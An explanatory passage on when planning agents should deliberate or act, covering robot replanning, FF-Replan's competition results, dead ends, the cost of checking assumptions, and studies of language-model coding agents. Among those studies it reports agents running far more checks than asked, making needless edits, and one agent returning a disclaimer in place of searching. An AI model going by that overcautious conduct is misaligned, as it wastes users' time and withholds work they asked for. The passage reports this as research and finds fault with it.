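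The navigation planner sends the deliberator two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how far Milou has achieved its current intention and one for how adequate its current plan is. Milou reconsiders where to go when the first number rises or the second falls. Unlike the Tileworld rule, this method responds to actual events and doesn't require information about how often doors close.

In a simulated run, Milou first heads for room A, which is closer. After about 20 seconds, its sensors detect that the main door is closed, and the plan's adequacy drops to 0. The planner finds another way in through a cluttered corridor, but this route's adequacy is only 0.2. The deliberator then decides to visit room B first, and Milou turns around.

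When Milou comes back from B, the door to A is still closed and the adequacy drops again. The deliberator reconsiders but has no alternative left, so it keeps the intention, and Milou goes through the corridor. By Wooldridge and Parsons's condition, this second reconsideration was a mistake because it changed nothing. It still seems a sensible precaution, since the deliberator had to check whether it had another option.

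Parsons and colleagues also added a short delay before the deliberator responds to a fall in adequacy. This gives the planner time to solve the problem, for example by finding another door, before the deliberator drops the room as a destination. A designer can therefore make a robot change its route more readily than its destination.

The run shows that the two programs can work together, but not how much time the method saves, because Parsons and colleagues didn't compare Milou with a bold or cautious robot. They describe the work as a feasibility study and say that only intensive testing in real environments will verify the idea. The method is also better at detecting trouble than opportunities. If someone opened a door that offered a shortcut, the deliberator couldn't detect it.

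Milou wasted part of its trip because its planner keeps no lasting record of closed doors, a problem unrelated to how often Milou reconsidered its plan. When Milou set off from B, it planned a route through the main door it had found closed earlier. It assumed the door was open until it got there and found it closed.

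## What goes wrong when an agent acts on assumptions it has not checked?

Milou's trip to fetch crisps depended on an open door and many other things the robot had never checked. For example, the floor had to be dry enough for its wheels, and the crisps had to be in the room.

Nobody can list all the conditions that a real action needs in order to succeed. This is called the qualification problem, and John McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be there, unbroken, and fit each other. The boat must not leak or be chained to the bank, and there are always more conditions to add. An agent that had to confirm them all first would never act, so every agent that acts is assuming something.

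Designers commonly let the agent assume that things are normal, act on a plan that depends on this, and make a new plan if the assumption fails. This is called replanning. It works well when the agent can still reach its goal after finding out that it was wrong.

### Treating unseen ground as open

A robot in an unfamiliar building has to plan a route across ground it hasn't seen. Under the "freespace assumption", it treats all of that ground as passable. It plans the shortest route on that basis, sets off, and adds any obstacles it detects to its map. When one blocks its route, it plans again from where it is. *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain* describes D\* Lite, a method for replanning quickly.

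The robot could instead plan for every possible set of obstacles. Researchers call this the Canadian traveller problem, after a driver who finds out whether a road is blocked only on reaching it. *Route Planning under Uncertainty* explains that the problem is hard to solve exactly because the planner has to treat the same location as a different state for each set of roads the driver has seen so far. With 20 doors that are each open, closed or not yet seen, every location in the building has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations. A robot that makes the freespace assumption plans for one combination at a time.

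Suppose a known route takes 16 steps, and an unexplored corridor would take 10. If the corridor is blocked, the robot finds out after 6 steps, walks back and takes the known route, for a total of 28. With a probability *p* that the corridor is blocked, the average is

10(1 − *p*) + 28*p* = 10 + 18*p*.

This is less than 16 when *p* is below one third, so the robot can be wrong fairly often and still save time. But a robot that assumes the corridor is open doesn't take *p* into account, so it would try the corridor even if the corridor were blocked four times in five, and would then average 24.4 steps. MIT's *Researchers help robots navigate efficiently in uncertain environments* describes an algorithm that chooses which shortcuts to try, to reduce the total travel time while limiting the chance of meeting an impassable obstacle.

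If nothing in the building moves, the robot can't replan forever. Each failed route adds at least one obstacle to its map, so with 50 obstacles it replans at most 50 times. This requires the robot to remember the obstacles, which Milou didn't, and to be able to turn back. It may still travel a long way. Koenig and Smirnov (1997), in *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption*, show that the method has good performance guarantees on some kinds of map, such as grids, but that its worst case is not the best achievable in general. For cases where that matters, they offer another algorithm whose guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible.

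*Performance Bounds for Planning in Unknown Terrain* (Koenig, Smirnov and Tovey, 2003) studies two planning methods that had worked on real robots, though nobody had analysed how far from optimal they could be. Engineers used them because planning for every contingency was typically intractable.

### FF-Replan

A planner can also make assumptions about what its actions will do. Suppose picking up a block works three times in four, and otherwise the block falls onto the table. FF-Replan, a program from 2004, deletes the probabilities and passes the problem to an ordinary planner called FF, as if picking up a block always worked. It then carries out FF's plan until something unexpected happens, and calls FF again from the new situation.

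In 2004, FF-Replan won the overall category of the first international competition for planning with uncertain outcomes. Seven teams entered ten planners, and most of the entries reasoned about the probabilities. In the main set, 14 of the 20 problems were about stacking blocks or delivering boxes. Each planner had 15 minutes for 30 attempts at a problem. *The First Probabilistic Track of IPC* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) gives the organizers' account.

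*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) reports that the program succeeded in all 30 attempts on 12 of those 14 problems. No other entry did so on more than five, apart from planners that used human advice or learned rules for these particular tasks. The problems suited FF-Replan because mistakes only wasted time. The robot can pick up a dropped block, and a truck that gets lost, as happened on one drive in five, can continue from wherever it ends up. A planner that allowed for these accidents would choose much the same actions but need far more computation.

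FF-Replan did worse on the other six problems. The table also includes a version that Yoon and colleagues tested after the competition. The winning version assumed that each action would have its most likely outcome. The later one treated each possible outcome as a separate action, as if the planner could choose to roll a six.

| Problem | Successes in 30, winning version | Successes in 30, later version |
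|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 |
| Filing | 14 | 29 |
| Driving, with no breakdown service | 7 | 7 |
| Driving, with a breakdown service | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with discs that can be lost | 0 | 11 |
| Air travel | 0 | 30 |

The air travel problem shows that an unchecked assumption can also stop an agent from acting. Each attempt to finish boarding the plane has a 1 in 20 chance of success, so the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. The winning version assumed that outcome, so it treated boarding as impossible and could not find a plan. It failed all 30 times, although an agent that kept trying would have boarded with no penalty for the extra attempts.

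With the exploding blocks, the assumption was too optimistic. Each unexploded block has a 30% chance of exploding when the robot puts it down, and an explosion destroys whatever is underneath. If the robot starts by putting seven blocks on the table, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.7⁷) of destroying the table. The best plan sets off dangerous blocks on top of ones the robot doesn't need, and succeeds 49% of the time. FF-Replan succeeded in 10% of its attempts, but no other entry succeeded at all, and several didn't attempt the problem. A planner that represents the danger can still fail if it can't work out what to do about it in the time available.

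Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version on the problems from the 2006 competition, where it did better than the official winner. They were surprised when it succeeded in over 80% of attempts at a new set of driving problems, but found that many of these didn't require a careful choice of route and that the program had apparently been lucky on some of the others. The organizers of the 2004 competition had reached a similar conclusion about their own problems, namely that adding random failures to an ordinary planning task doesn't make it hard for a program that replans.

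### Mistakes that can't be undone

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems are hard for such a program. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarizes their conditions. The agent must have more than one way to reach its goal, and its choices must affect which one it takes. There must also be a dead end, a situation from which the agent cannot reach the goal. At some point, the agent must have a choice between two actions that could both lead to the goal but carry different risks of the dead end.

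In one example from the planning literature, you are stuck on a roof because your ladder has fallen. If you call for help, someone will certainly put it back. You could also climb down without it, but there is a 40% chance that you will fall and break your neck, and replanning can't help you after that. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it because it takes fewer steps.

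A planner can avoid this mistake by giving an outcome with probability *p* a penalty of −ln *p*. The climb then has a penalty of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and calling for help has none. But this method only finds the single most likely course of events that leads to the goal. Suppose a robot can take either a lift that breaks down for good 40% of the time or whichever of four buses comes first. Each bus is equally likely to come first, and all four go to the robot's destination. Each bus has a penalty of −ln 0.25 = 1.39 and the lift has a penalty of 0.51, so the robot takes the lift, although taking the first bus would always get it there.

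Little and Thiébaux's tyre problem is now a standard test. A car has to travel between two corners of a triangle of one-way roads. In the version that *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024) uses, every move has a 50% chance of causing a flat tyre. After a flat, the car can continue if a spare is available. Otherwise it is stuck for good. *Action Schema Networks* (2017) notes that the spares are placed so that the most reliable route is also the longest, around the outside edge of the triangle.

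In a small version of the problem, the direct road from A to C has one stop, with no spare tire, and the road through B has three stops, each with a spare. A flat on arrival at C doesn't matter.

| Stops on the direct road | Moves, direct road | Chance of arriving, direct road | Moves through B | Chance of arriving through B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 12.5% | 8 | 100% |
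| 7 | 8 | 0.8% | 16 | 100% |

FF-Replan takes the direct road. In the simplified problem it gives to FF, the car can always avoid a flat, so spare tyres are useless and the road through B is just a detour. When the car gets a flat, FF-Replan looks for a new plan and correctly finds that there isn't one. The car needed to take the road through B when it was still at A, before the flat.

How bad this is depends on the penalty for getting stuck. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) gives the car 10 points for arriving, −10 for getting stuck and −0.1 for each step. With this scoring, the direct road on the small triangle would average about −0.15 points, while the road through B would score 9.6, minus a small amount for handling the tyres.

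The 2004 driving problem was a milder case of this, with a 15% chance of a flat tire on each move. The shortest route took nine moves, and Younes and colleagues put its chance of success at 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. FF-Replan's 7 successes in 30 match this. The best plan takes detours to pick up spare tires, which let the car continue after a flat, and succeeds about 57% of the time.

In the other driving problem, the car could call a breakdown service, so FF-Replan arrived every time. But each call deducted 100 points, as much as the car earned by arriving. Nine moves deduct 9 points, and there are 1.2 breakdowns on average before the last move, so the average score is 100 − 9 − 120 = −29. An agent that collected spares, and gave up if it got stuck, would average almost 45. Comparing the two by how often they arrived would favor FF-Replan, despite its lower score.

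Sometimes an agent doesn't discover its mistake until much later. In a problem from *Action Schema Networks*, a driver delivers a pizza and returns to the shop. At each toll booth on the way out, the driver can use a step to pay or go straight through. On the way back, the operator of each unpaid booth has a 50% chance of crushing the car with a barrier. With three booths, skipping all the tolls saves three steps but leaves a 12.5% chance of getting home. An agent that replans only after something goes wrong will have no reason to change its plan until after it has delivered the pizza.

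### Planning for some bad luck

Yoon and colleagues tried a partial remedy. Before each move, their program simulates every available action several times, using FF-Replan to choose the later actions in each simulation, and takes the action with the best average result. This significantly improved its results on the 2006 exploding blocks problems, but it is slower. With 10 available actions and 20 simulations of each, the program has to run 200 simulations before making one move.

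*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) describes another method, which draws the random outcomes in advance and makes a plan that suits them. It does this many times and uses the results to choose the next action. The planner outperformed FF-Replan on many problems, but it can fail because each plan relies on outcomes that the agent can't know in advance. Suppose there is a pit behind one of two doors, and a longer route avoids both. In each simulated future, the pit's location is set before the plan is made, so the plan goes through the safe door and the longer route never looks best. A robot that uses this method has a 50% chance of falling into the pit.

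Optimistic planning still has an advantage when time is short. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) compares a standard planner, which simulates possible futures, with a greedy one that heads for intermediate goals. On an ordinary tyre problem, the greedy planner did better when each could run fewer than 10 simulations, but its advantage gradually disappeared as the number rose. On the triangle, the intermediate goals can lead it onto the unsafe road.

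Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common, for instance when actions can fail or resources are limited. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, argues that always choosing the plan with the lowest risk of a dead end can make an agent overly conservative. He instead allows any plan whose risk is below a chosen threshold. For example, a threshold of 1% lets a robot take a 20-minute route with a 0.4% risk instead of a three-hour route with a 0.1% risk.

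### When to check an assumption

Checking an assumption takes time, so it should meet the same test as any other use of time before acting. Suppose the assumption is false with probability *p*, the check reveals this with probability *d*, and finding out in time would avoid a loss of *L*. If the check costs *c*, it is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a robot is about to drive onto a ramp that may not hold its weight. The robot loses 200 points if the ramp collapses and 5 points if it tests the ramp first. The test detects 90% of weak ramps. If 5% of ramps are weak, testing avoids an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 200 = 9 points, so the robot should test. If 2% are weak, testing avoids an average loss of only 3.6 points, so the robot should drive on without testing. Testing breaks even when about 2.8% of ramps are weak.

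*L* is the loss that the check would prevent, which may be much smaller than the loss from the failure. If the robot could drive back off a sagging ramp and lose just 20 points, the test would be worth making only if at least 28% of ramps were weak. So it can be sensible for a robot to explore an unseen corridor without checking it but foolish to drive onto an untested ramp, even if its assumptions about the two are equally likely to be wrong.

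False alarms also reduce the test's value. If the test wrongly rejects one sound ramp in ten, and each rejection sends the robot on a detour that loses 40 points, the robot loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.8 points on average. This nearly cancels the test's advantage of 9 − 5 = 4 points.

The rule is harder to apply to many assumptions at once. Suppose a plan depends on 1,000 independent conditions, each with a 0.1% chance of being false, and the robot loses 200 points if any of them is false. Checking one condition uses 5 points and saves only 0.18 on average, so the robot shouldn't check it. But the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A trial run of all the conditions together that catches 90% of failures would save about 114 points, so it would be worthwhile even if it used 50. Similarly, rowing a few strokes along the bank before heading out tests the oars, the rowlocks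 and several conditions that nobody thought to list.

An agent can't apply the rule to an assumption it hasn't noticed. Dennett's R1 never considered whether anything else would come out with the wagon, so it had no probability to put into the formula.

### Where does the 5% come from?

The robot's decision to test the ramp depends on the 5% figure, which is also an assumption. If the figure came from 20 earlier ramps, one of which was weak, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 25%. The test is worth making across most of that range, but not at the low end. Even with 10 weak ramps out of 200, the plausible range is about 2.4% to 9%, which still includes rates too low to justify the test.

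Checking the 5% figure too would restart the regress of deciding how to decide. In practice the designer stops the regress by choosing a figure, and one that is too high is usually safer than one that is too low. If the robot tests every ramp because it assumes 5% are weak when only 1% are, it wastes 3.2 points per ramp. If it skips the test because it assumes 2% are weak when 20% are, it loses 31 points per ramp. But if the designer exaggerates every risk, the robot will spend its time on checks, much as R1D1 spent its time on proofs.

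*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) gives each stretch of a robot's map an expected travel time and a probability of getting through, and updates the probabilities as the robot works. For example, if a robot failed on one of its first 20 trips along a corridor and on three of the next 10, simple counting would raise its estimated chance of failure there from 5% to 13%. The robot would then start taking routes that had looked too slow.

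Learning of this kind works best for failures the robot can survive. If a weak ramp destroys a robot, that robot's record ends, and the records of the surviving robots contain no such failures. Twenty safe crossings don't show that the ramps are safe, since a robot facing a 14% risk each time would still have about a 5% chance of making all twenty safely. The makers can get a better estimate by combining the records of all their robots, including the wrecked ones, or by testing ramps in a workshop until they break.

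The detection rate can be wrong too. Suppose a robot's camera sees a glass door as an open doorway. If the robot checks by looking again with the same camera, it will probably make the same mistake, even if the check worked well on wooden doors. Touching the door would be a better check.

### What the precautions cost

*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, compares several ways of coping with uncertainty, using a planetary rover as its example. It lists dead ends and lost opportunities among the problems with replanning. Conservative plans waste time. If six drives usually take 10 minutes each but could take 20, a rover that reserves 20 minutes for each will usually have an hour left over. Plans with a separate branch for each contingency avoid this waste, but the paper describes them as "very difficult" to make.

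An agent can often protect itself with a smaller loss by starting with a step it can undo. At the ramp, the robot could put its front wheels on first and feel whether the surface gives. Suppose the delay loses 3 points, but the test reduces the loss from a weak ramp to 20. The robot could also ask a member of staff, who always knows the answer, but waiting for a reply would lose 8 points. The table gives the average total loss for each option, including losses from the failures it doesn't prevent.

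| What the robot does | 1% of ramps weak | 5% of ramps weak | 50% of ramps weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on at once | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Makes the test described above | 5.2 | 6 | 15 |
| Tries its front wheels first | 3.2 | 4 | 13 |
| Asks someone | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If weak ramps are very rare, even the quickest precaution isn't worth the delay. Trying the front wheels first is best when 5% of ramps are weak, and asking becomes best once more than a quarter are. Some actions have no reversible first step, though, such as one that carries a 40% chance of falling off a roof.

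An agent can also avoid acting on a bad assumption by delaying the choice that depends on it. Least-commitment planners leave open the order of their actions, and which objects to use, until something forces a decision. If such a planner has to paint a ceiling and a ladder, it leaves the two jobs unordered at first. It puts the ceiling first once it finds that it needs the ladder to reach the ceiling and that nobody can climb a freshly painted ladder. A planner that guessed the order at the start might have to undo its work.

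The filing problem in the 2004 competition shows how much an agent can save by learning before it commits. The agent has 30 files and 5 folders, and can look up which folder each file belongs in without penalty. Fetching a folder adds a penalty of 100 points, and filing a document adds 1. If the agent handles the files one at a time, its total penalty is 30 × 101 = 3,030 points. If it looks up all the files first and then fetches each folder once, the total is at most 530.

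Delaying decisions also causes problems. Each time a least-commitment planner adds an action, it has to check whether that action could interfere with others in any of the orders still possible, which can slow planning. The agent may also lose an option by waiting, as when the last train leaves before the agent has decided whether to take it. An agent that can always find a reason to put off choosing its first action has the Hamlet syndrome.

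Asking helps because another person may know about a condition the agent would never have thought of. But it can be too expensive, as in the driving problem, where giving up was better than calling the breakdown service. The agent also has to wait for an answer, and if it asks too often, people may stop answering carefully. Some language-model agents have the opposite problem and ask too rarely.

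Finally, the designer can specify conditions that force the agent to review its plan. FF-Replan does this by replanning whenever it reaches an unexpected state, but on the triangle this happens only after the car is stuck. A real robot using this rule as it stands would hardly move, because sensor readings rarely match predictions exactly, and it would stop to review its plan each time it measured 9.98 metres instead of 10.

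A better condition is to review the plan before any action that the agent can't undo. If a robot takes 100 actions an hour, two of them irreversible, and loses 5 points per review, it loses 10 points an hour by reviewing those two, compared with 500 by reviewing them all. But the designer has to list the irreversible actions in advance, and the qualification problem makes that list unreliable. Closing a door is easy to undo unless it locks, and an agent that drives past a toll booth may have to pay to drive back.

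## Do language-model agents think too long or act too soon?

Many planning agents are now built around a language model, which writes out its reasoning and calls tools such as a web search or a file editor. A coding agent, for example, gets a description of a bug and has to change the code to fix it. It can fail as R1D1 did, by reasoning about a file it could simply open, or as R1 did, by editing the file before finding the cause of the bug.

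### Reasoning and tool calls

Most of these agents follow a pattern called ReAct, which Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, describe as a single stream of text in which reasoning alternates with actions:

1. The model reads the task and the record of everything that has happened so far.
2. It writes some reasoning, for instance that the error message points to the date parser.
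3. It writes a tool call, such as a command to open the parser's file.
4. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the record.
5. The model starts again from the longer record, until it submits its work or the harness stops it.

The written reasoning is deliberation. Tool calls are harder to classify, because many, such as opening a file or running a test, only gather information.

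The model has no separate procedure for estimating whether more reasoning would help. It stops reasoning when the next thing it writes is a tool call or an answer, and it learned when to do this in training. The harness usually sets a fixed limit on turns or tokens (the small units of text the model produces), and a default action for when the agent reaches it, such as submitting the code as it stands. When the instructions leave something out, the agent's default is usually to guess and carry on.

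### The 2025 study of overthinking

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check each fix. Some were reasoning models, which their developers had trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Cuadron and colleagues define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They describe three patterns:

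- In analysis paralysis, the agent writes ever more elaborate plans and carries out little of them.
- In rogue actions, the agent responds to an error by issuing several actions at once, each of which assumes that the one before it worked.
- In premature disengagement, the agent ends the task because its reasoning predicts how things will turn out, without testing the prediction.

The Hamlet syndrome refers only to analysis paralysis. An agent that issues five commands without waiting for the first result is acting too soon, as is one that quits without running a test.

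Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the log of each run and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. A score up to 3 meant the agent interacted with its environment appropriately, and a score of 8 or more meant it ignored feedback completely. The judge wasn't told whether the fix had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

Across about 4,000 runs, reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. Models with higher scores solved fewer issues. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 percentage points lower among the others.

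Cuadron and colleagues then ran o1 more than once on its low-effort setting, which limits how many tokens it spends on reasoning, and submitted the run with the lowest overthinking score.

| Method | Issues solved | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, one run | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, lower-scoring of two runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, lowest-scoring of three runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
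| High effort, one run | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Choosing from three cheap runs did slightly better than one expensive run and cost $200 less. But the costs given for the cheap runs are exact multiples of $400, so they apparently exclude the cost of having the judge read the logs.

### Does overthinking cause the failures?

The link between models' overthinking scores and their success could have another cause, since a lack of ability could produce both high scores and failures. In the two model families that Cuadron and colleagues compared at three sizes, smaller models overthought more, and smaller models also tend to be worse programmers.

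Choosing between runs avoids this problem because it compares runs of the same model on the same bug. But failure may also lead to overthinking. A run that takes a wrong turn early will encounter more errors, and rogue actions are by definition a response to errors. Cuadron and colleagues similarly speculate that small models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures.

The score also partly measures failure directly. An agent that gives up without testing anything has probably not fixed the bug, and the judge can see that it gave up. Submitting the lower-scoring run may therefore help mainly by discarding runs that have visibly gone wrong. That doesn't mean those runs would have succeeded with less thought.

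With high effort, o1 spent more tokens on reasoning than with low effort, but it solved more issues and had a slightly lower overthinking score, 2.43 against 2.77. (Cuadron and colleagues say the low-effort score is 35% higher, but these averages differ by only 14%.) If long reasoning were the main problem, high effort should have made the results worse. What they call overthinking is closer to ignoring evidence, which an agent can do in very few words.

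The closest thing to an experiment was a change in how o1 called its tools. With native function calling, a built-in format for tool calls, high-effort o1 solved 47.7% of the issues instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. But the new format could have helped in ways other than reducing overthinking, such as preventing badly formed commands. On a separate test of tool use, the same change raised o1's success only from 36% to 41%, and Cuadron and colleagues conclude that function calling can't explain the whole improvement. A cleaner test would be to interrupt a random half of the runs after a set amount of planning, force the agent to make a tool call, and compare the results with the other half.

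*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares the same agent with written thinking switched on and off. In one case, the thinking agent tried to solve a computational problem by reasoning alone and got it wrong, while the other version called the code tool. In another, the thinking agent concluded that it couldn't access an online document and returned a disclaimer without searching for it. These selected cases show that thinking can stop an agent from acting, but they don't establish how often this happens.

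### Stopping early and going in circles

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on tasks that require long exploration. In one, the agent walks around a grid to work out the hidden effects of five letters. In another, it crosses alien organisms in a laboratory to learn how they inherit traits. In a third, a hidden chain of rules transforms sequences of letters. The agent can submit its conclusions only once, and a judge model scores them.

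Some models submitted too early and others too late, so Luo, Zhang and colleagues ran each task both with a fixed number of steps and with the agent free to choose when to stop. In the laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 71 tool calls when the number of experiments was fixed and 12 when it could choose when to stop. With the same freedom on the letter sequences, Qwen3-235b went from 99 tool calls to 25, and its score fell by 6.4 points.

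Stopping earlier didn't always lower scores. DeepSeek-V3's score in the laboratory rose slightly, so most of its extra calls had apparently been useless. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points on the grid and in the laboratory when it could choose when to stop. Luo, Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the fixed number of steps had been too small. But in the laboratory, Gemini made 33 tool calls when it had that choice and 69 when it didn't, so it may instead have gained by stopping sooner.

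They also sorted the failures by type. In premature convergence, the agent stops looking for alternatives to its first hypothesis, even when the evidence goes against it. In repetitive looping, it repeats steps that no longer yield new information. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 spent dozens of steps repeating a cycle in which it crossed a blue organism with a white one, wrote a note and looked up the offspring. Its notes repeatedly listed investigating the lethal gene combinations as a next step, but each time it made another blue-white cross instead.

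This agent had a sensible next step written down but never took it, even though it took plenty of other actions and didn't get stuck reasoning. That makes it a case of the Hamlet syndrome that a count of tool calls would miss.

Giving an agent more steps doesn't reliably improve its score. Luo, Zhang and colleagues gave GLM-4.5 between 25 and 150 steps, with 32 runs at each setting. On the grid, its average score peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In the laboratory, it did best with 25 steps. GLM-4.5 did better when the harness cleared the record as the record neared the model's maximum length and had the agent continue from its own notes.

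The 33 people who tried the tasks averaged 26.5 points, compared with 14.3 for the best model. All five models are at least a year old, so the gap does not measure what current models can do.

### Guessing instead of asking

An agent can also act too soon by guessing what its instructions leave out. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out most of the error messages and code. They compared how the agent did with the full report, with the vague one, and with the vague one plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

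When the instructions required the agent to ask questions, it solved up to 74% more issues than it did from the vague report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4's runs grew from 65 steps to 75 when it asked questions.

The agents almost never asked questions without being told to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either a full or a vague report, with instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees.

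| Model | Encouragement to ask | Vague reports where it didn't ask | Full reports where it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any | 100% | 0% |

Encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 3.5 much better at asking when details were missing, but it also asked more often when it had all the information it needed. Llama asked nearly every time, whatever the report contained. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was about as good a programmer as Claude Sonnet 4, so a model can be good at programming without being able to notice what is missing.

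The better agents also explored the code before asking questions. The Claude Sonnet models then asked an average of about four, mostly about things they couldn't learn from the code. When Qwen 3 Coder had to ask, it asked six questions immediately, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

The gains would probably be smaller with real users, who tend to leave in more technical detail than GPT-4o did and may be less patient than a simulated user who always replies. The second experiment also counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that explored for longer before asking.

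### Current models

Agents built on late-2026 models have a different typical fault, which is to keep working after they have finished. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured how long coding agents continued after their first correct patch (a code change that fixes the bug). In successful runs with five models, between a third and more than half of the steps came after that point. Little of the extra work was further code editing.

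In *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of extra work, checking more than the task requires. An agent might rerun a test that has already passed, or run every test in the project when the user asked for one. The researchers gave four current models 48 tasks in two versions, one that stated how much checking to do and one that left it to the agent.

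| Model | Runs with excess checking, amount stated | Runs with excess checking, amount not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% |

The models can stop when someone tells them where to, but otherwise they keep checking. Although the extra checks made practically no difference to whether a run succeeded, a run with them typically took 46% longer than one without them by the same agent on the same task.

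Whether this is a fault depends partly on what counts as excess. Running a project's full set of tests is a normal precaution that a careful programmer might take without being told. Suppose the extra checks take 50 seconds, and a missed bug would take a developer two hours to fix. Even if we value the agent's time as highly as the developer's, the checks are worth running if they catch such a bug in at least 1 run in 144. Rerunning a passed test on unchanged code is harder to defend, because the result is very unlikely to change what the agent does next.

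*ParanoiaEval* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by using pairs of coding tasks that differ only in whether the agent can see evidence that a precaution is unnecessary. It draws its situations from 18,922 sessions between developers and coding agents. Luo, Liu and colleagues report that leading models took the precaution in 11% to 59% of runs even when they could see that evidence.

Agents also still change code they should leave alone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), agents received reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The project's history included the fix, but the agents still made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. An instruction to either fix the bug or abstain reduced these edits without harming the agents' work on the original faulty code. On other faulty code, however, it made them too passive. They were already passive there without the instruction,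 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 making a meaningful edit in only 29% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 24%.

So newer models still act when they shouldn't and fail to act when needed. These experiments measure different things from the 2025 ones, so they don't show whether analysis paralysis or repetitive looping has become rarer.

### Budgets and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to limit the agent's reasoning from outside, either roughly with an effort setting or exactly with a token budget. A single budget for all tasks has the same drawback as R2D1's five-minute limit, since it gives easy and hard problems the same allowance. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* therefore estimates a budget for each problem from how complex it looks, and reports much shorter reasoning with a slight loss of accuracy. A related method, *BudgetThinker*, inserts reminders of the remaining budget into the text so that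 the model can finish its reasoning before it is cut off.

There is good reason to expect that models could reason less without losing accuracy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks, and then falls. Wrong answers also often come with longer reasoning than right ones, but this doesn't show that length causes errors, because hard questions could cause both.

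Too small a budget also does harm, as the low-effort runs of o1 suggest. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found that one agent design reasoned too much or too little depending on the model and the task. Changing the budget can't help much when the agent lacks the ability to do the task. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, the small open models tested in the paper never got more than about 12% right, no matter how long they reasoned or how often they used tools.

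Stopping a coding agent at its first correct patch would save roughly a third to more than half of the steps in its successful runs, but nobody can tell during the run which patch is correct. In *Termination Lag*, the first patch was correct between 38% and 82% of the time, depending on the set-up, so an agent that always submitted its first patch would fail most of its tasks in the worst set-up. A more practical rule is to stop once the tests the user asked for have passed. Stating such a rule in the instructions reduced excess checking from 64% to under 3% of runs for GPT-6.1 Sol, without any training.

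When agents edit too soon, the harness can delay the edit instead. In *PAUSE* (2026), the harness blocks the agent's first attempt to edit the source code and has a planner write a repair plan from what the agent has found so far. The agent then continues with that plan in its record. The harness intervenes only once, so it can't trap the agent in repeated planning.

### Training a model to stop

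Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding right answers, and this gives a model no reason to be brief. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves a version of this claim. In its model, a problem requires *K* successful steps of reasoning, each attempted step succeeds with some probability, and the reasoner chooses when to stop. Training maximizes

*E*[*R*] − λ*E*[*T*],

where *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *T* is the number of steps, and λ is the penalty per step. Ordinary training sets λ to zero.

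Suppose a problem needs three successful steps, each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and the reasoner can't tell which attempts have succeeded.

| Attempts | Chance of a right answer | Gain from the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | |
| 4 | 81.9% | 30.7 points |
| 5 | 94.2% | 12.3 points |
| 6 | 98.3% | 4.1 points |
| 7 | 99.5% | 1.2 points |

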